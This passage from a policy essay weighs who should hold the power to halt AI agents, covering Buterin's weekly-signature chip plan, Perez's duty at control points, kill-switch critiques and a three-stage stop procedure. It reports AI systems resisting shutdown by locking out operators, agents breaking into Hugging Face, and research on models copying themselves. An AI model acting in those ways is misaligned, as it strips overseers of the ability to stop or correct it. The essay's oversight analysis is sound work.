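Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed a much more drastic kind of joint control in his January 2025 essay *d/acc: one year later*. Industrial-scale AI hardware would contain a chip that lets it keep running only if three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, sign an approval every week. The same signatures would cover every machine, so the three bodies couldn't switch off one country's hardware and leave another's running.

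Buterin wanted a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two, to gain time in a crisis. He would turn to it only if making companies liable for harm proved too weak.

Tether's key holders must agree before freezing anything, whereas under Buterin's plan the three bodies would have to agree to keep the hardware running, so any one of them could stop it by refusing to sign. If USDC worked this way, nobody could send it on a Monday morning unless three organisations had signed over the weekend. Buterin's plan corresponds to "any one of the three" in the table, which misses very few emergencies but causes the most wrongful stops.

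The reply is that a signatory would find it hard to abuse a switch that also shuts down its allies' machines. That is a good defence against favouritism but a weaker one against a mistake or a diplomatic quarrel, because the harm would be worldwide. The plan also can't help with one runaway purchasing agent. Its scope makes sense only when many systems are dangerous at once, or when nobody can tell which one is.

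### A duty at every point of control

Perez doubts that any single holder of this power could stop an agent, because many companies control parts of an agent and "a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere". Perez proposes requiring whoever controls a point where an agent can be halted to maintain a working way to halt it there. Public authorities could also order an emergency interruption of the infrastructure that agents run on. Regulators and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to see the evidence that a stop depends on.

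Perez adds a second set of safeguards for when the stop fails, including fallbacks that don't rely on AI. For example, a water company might keep the equipment and staff to run its pumps by hand.

The response to the Binance theft is a good precedent because several companies together stopped far more of the stolen money than any of them could have alone.

A widely shared power can also go unused, as one of Perez's own examples shows. In February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Anyone there could have pressed the marked stop button. People walked past for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and McCluskey died ten days later. Perez also cites research suggesting that such inaction is unusual, since someone stepped in during nine out of ten public conflicts caught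 on camera.

The escalator riders were allowed to press the button but had no duty to. Perez would impose a duty on particular companies, which makes it harder for each to assume that another will act. The duty would need to cover responding to warnings as well as maintaining the controls, because OpenAI had working controls when the first warning came and chose not to use them.

A second worry is that giving more parties the power to stop an agent means more wrongful stops. A model provider, a cloud company, a bank and a freight company might each be able to interrupt the manufacturer's purchasing agent. But a law can require all of them to have that ability and still limit when each may use it. For instance, it could let the bank cancel the agent's card on its own judgment but require an order before the bank shuts off access to other services.

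### The case against a central switch

Some critics think a kill switch would be more dangerous than the agents. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a scenario in which a rogue AI has disabled air traffic control across the United States and is trying to take down the electricity grid. The AI has also changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it, so a switch that depends on those passwords would be useless.

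Someone who gained control of a switch for shutting down every large AI model could also cause a disaster by disrupting hospitals, banks and power companies at the same time. No issuer's freeze keys are known to have been stolen, which is mildly reassuring after nine years of USDT freezes. But the Drift theft shows that attackers can get round a requirement for several approvals, and a national AI switch would be a more tempting target than Drift.

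This is a strong argument against building one button that works across all providers, but a weaker one against the AI Kill Switch Act, under which the government would send an order to a company and its staff would carry it out. Providers can already turn off their own models, so the bill would mainly give the government the right to make them do it. An attacker could forge such an order, just as someone could forge a police request to Tether, so providers would need a reliable way to check who sent it.

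### What would settle the disagreements

Much of the dispute is about how quickly AI agents cause harm. If they do most of their damage in minutes, only automatic controls and people at the provider or deployer can respond in time. The Binance attackers took most of the money in about 20 minutes. But OpenAI's first warning came two weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, so an agency would have had time to investigate if anyone had told it.

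Incident reports could settle this if they recorded when someone first raised a credible alarm, when someone decided to stop the system, and when the system last did harm. If the harm usually continued for days after the alarm, it would be worth waiting for a slower holder with better evidence to decide. If the harm usually ended within an hour of the alarm, good monitoring would matter more than a right to order a stop.

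People also disagree about whether to trust companies or governments with this power, since both will make mistakes. Anthropic publishes how many of its bans it reverses, but no comparable count exists for government orders against AI systems. Independent reviewers could apply the same test to a random sample of stops ordered by each. The sample would have to include large cases, because one mistaken government order can affect more people than thousands of mistaken account bans.

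An audit of outcomes wouldn't reveal bad motives. Lin could assess the Pentagon's motives because the case gave her access to officials' emails and statements. The government's entire written justification was a four-page memorandum dated after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. Anyone who orders a stop should therefore have to record the reasons beforehand and keep the related messages for a reviewer.

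Sharing the power to stop agents can prevent abuse or multiply it, depending on the voting rule and how independent the holders are. Regulators could test independence with drills in which several bodies receive the same mix of genuine, mistaken and forged stop requests and each decides alone. If the bodies make the same mistakes, requiring another signature mostly adds delay.

Open-weight models limit what any of these holders can do, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. Buterin's plan exempts consumer hardware, so it would not cover models small enough to run on it. Blycha and colleagues cite Anthropic research from October 2026 suggesting that models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre.

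It would help to know what share of serious incidents involve agents that no provider could have cut off. Cloud companies, banks and other services could practise finding and blocking an open-weight agent that a test team had released in a controlled network. If they usually succeeded, they could hold the power to stop agents. If they failed, and open-weight agents caused much of the harm, laws aimed at large providers would offer little protection, and making hospitals or power grids hard to attack would matter more.

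### Splitting the roles

No single party is fast, well informed and impartial, but the power to stop an agent can be divided. One party could halt the agent briefly, a second could decide whether the halt should continue, and a third could review the decision later.

The provider, the deployer or a service that the agent uses is best placed to act first. The initial stop might last 24 hours, after which the deployer could restart the agent unless an independent body had confirmed the stop. That body would need technical staff and the right to see the evidence. A court could then review the case and hear from deployers and other users as well as the company that received the order.

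Suppose the provider's monitoring flags the manufacturer's purchasing agent on a Friday evening. The provider blocks new orders but lets the agent arrange transport for the 500 motors, and it tells the manufacturer what looked suspicious. The manufacturer sends proof that the new supplier is genuine. The independent body can lift the block on Saturday, and if it does nothing, the block ends that evening. If the agent turns out to be attacking the supplier's computers, the body can extend and widen the block.

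No outside body could confirm every stop, since Anthropic alone received about 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026. Providers would have to handle ordinary account bans themselves, subject to audits, and refer a case to the outside body only when a stop threatened a business, a public service or people's safety. A government order to withdraw a whole model would always qualify for referral.

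The confirming body could draw on independent evaluators embedded in AI companies. In September 2026 Amodei proposed placing such evaluators at leading developers, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. Perez points out that the proposal concerns the pace of AI development, not how to stop a running system. But the evaluators would know the models without having built them, so they would be well placed to give a second opinion.

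Under this arrangement, the government could still have ordered Fable 5 offline immediately in June. It would then have had to show the independent body its evidence within a day, and Anthropic could have responded to that evidence. Even if the body had agreed with the government, Anthropic would have known what it had to disprove, and its customers wouldn't have depended on private negotiations.

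The Hugging Face break-in would have been harder to handle, because for days nobody could tell whose agents to stop. A confirming body could at least have asked every large provider to search its systems for the same activity. OpenAI might then have found the stolen credentials before July 20.

The people in these roles have to be independent of one another. Hegseth both made the designation and ruled on Anthropic's request to reconsider it, and the AI Kill Switch Act would send a company's first appeal to the Secretary who issued the order. The confirming body would also have to do its own check of the target instead of assuming that the first party had checked it.

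Secret evidence is the hardest problem. A government may have good reason to hide how it learned of a threat, and judges who can't assess the evidence will tend to defer to officials. The independent body could employ people with security clearance and publish its conclusion without revealing the sources. Congress could also tell courts how much to defer, so that officials couldn't win a case just by citing national security.
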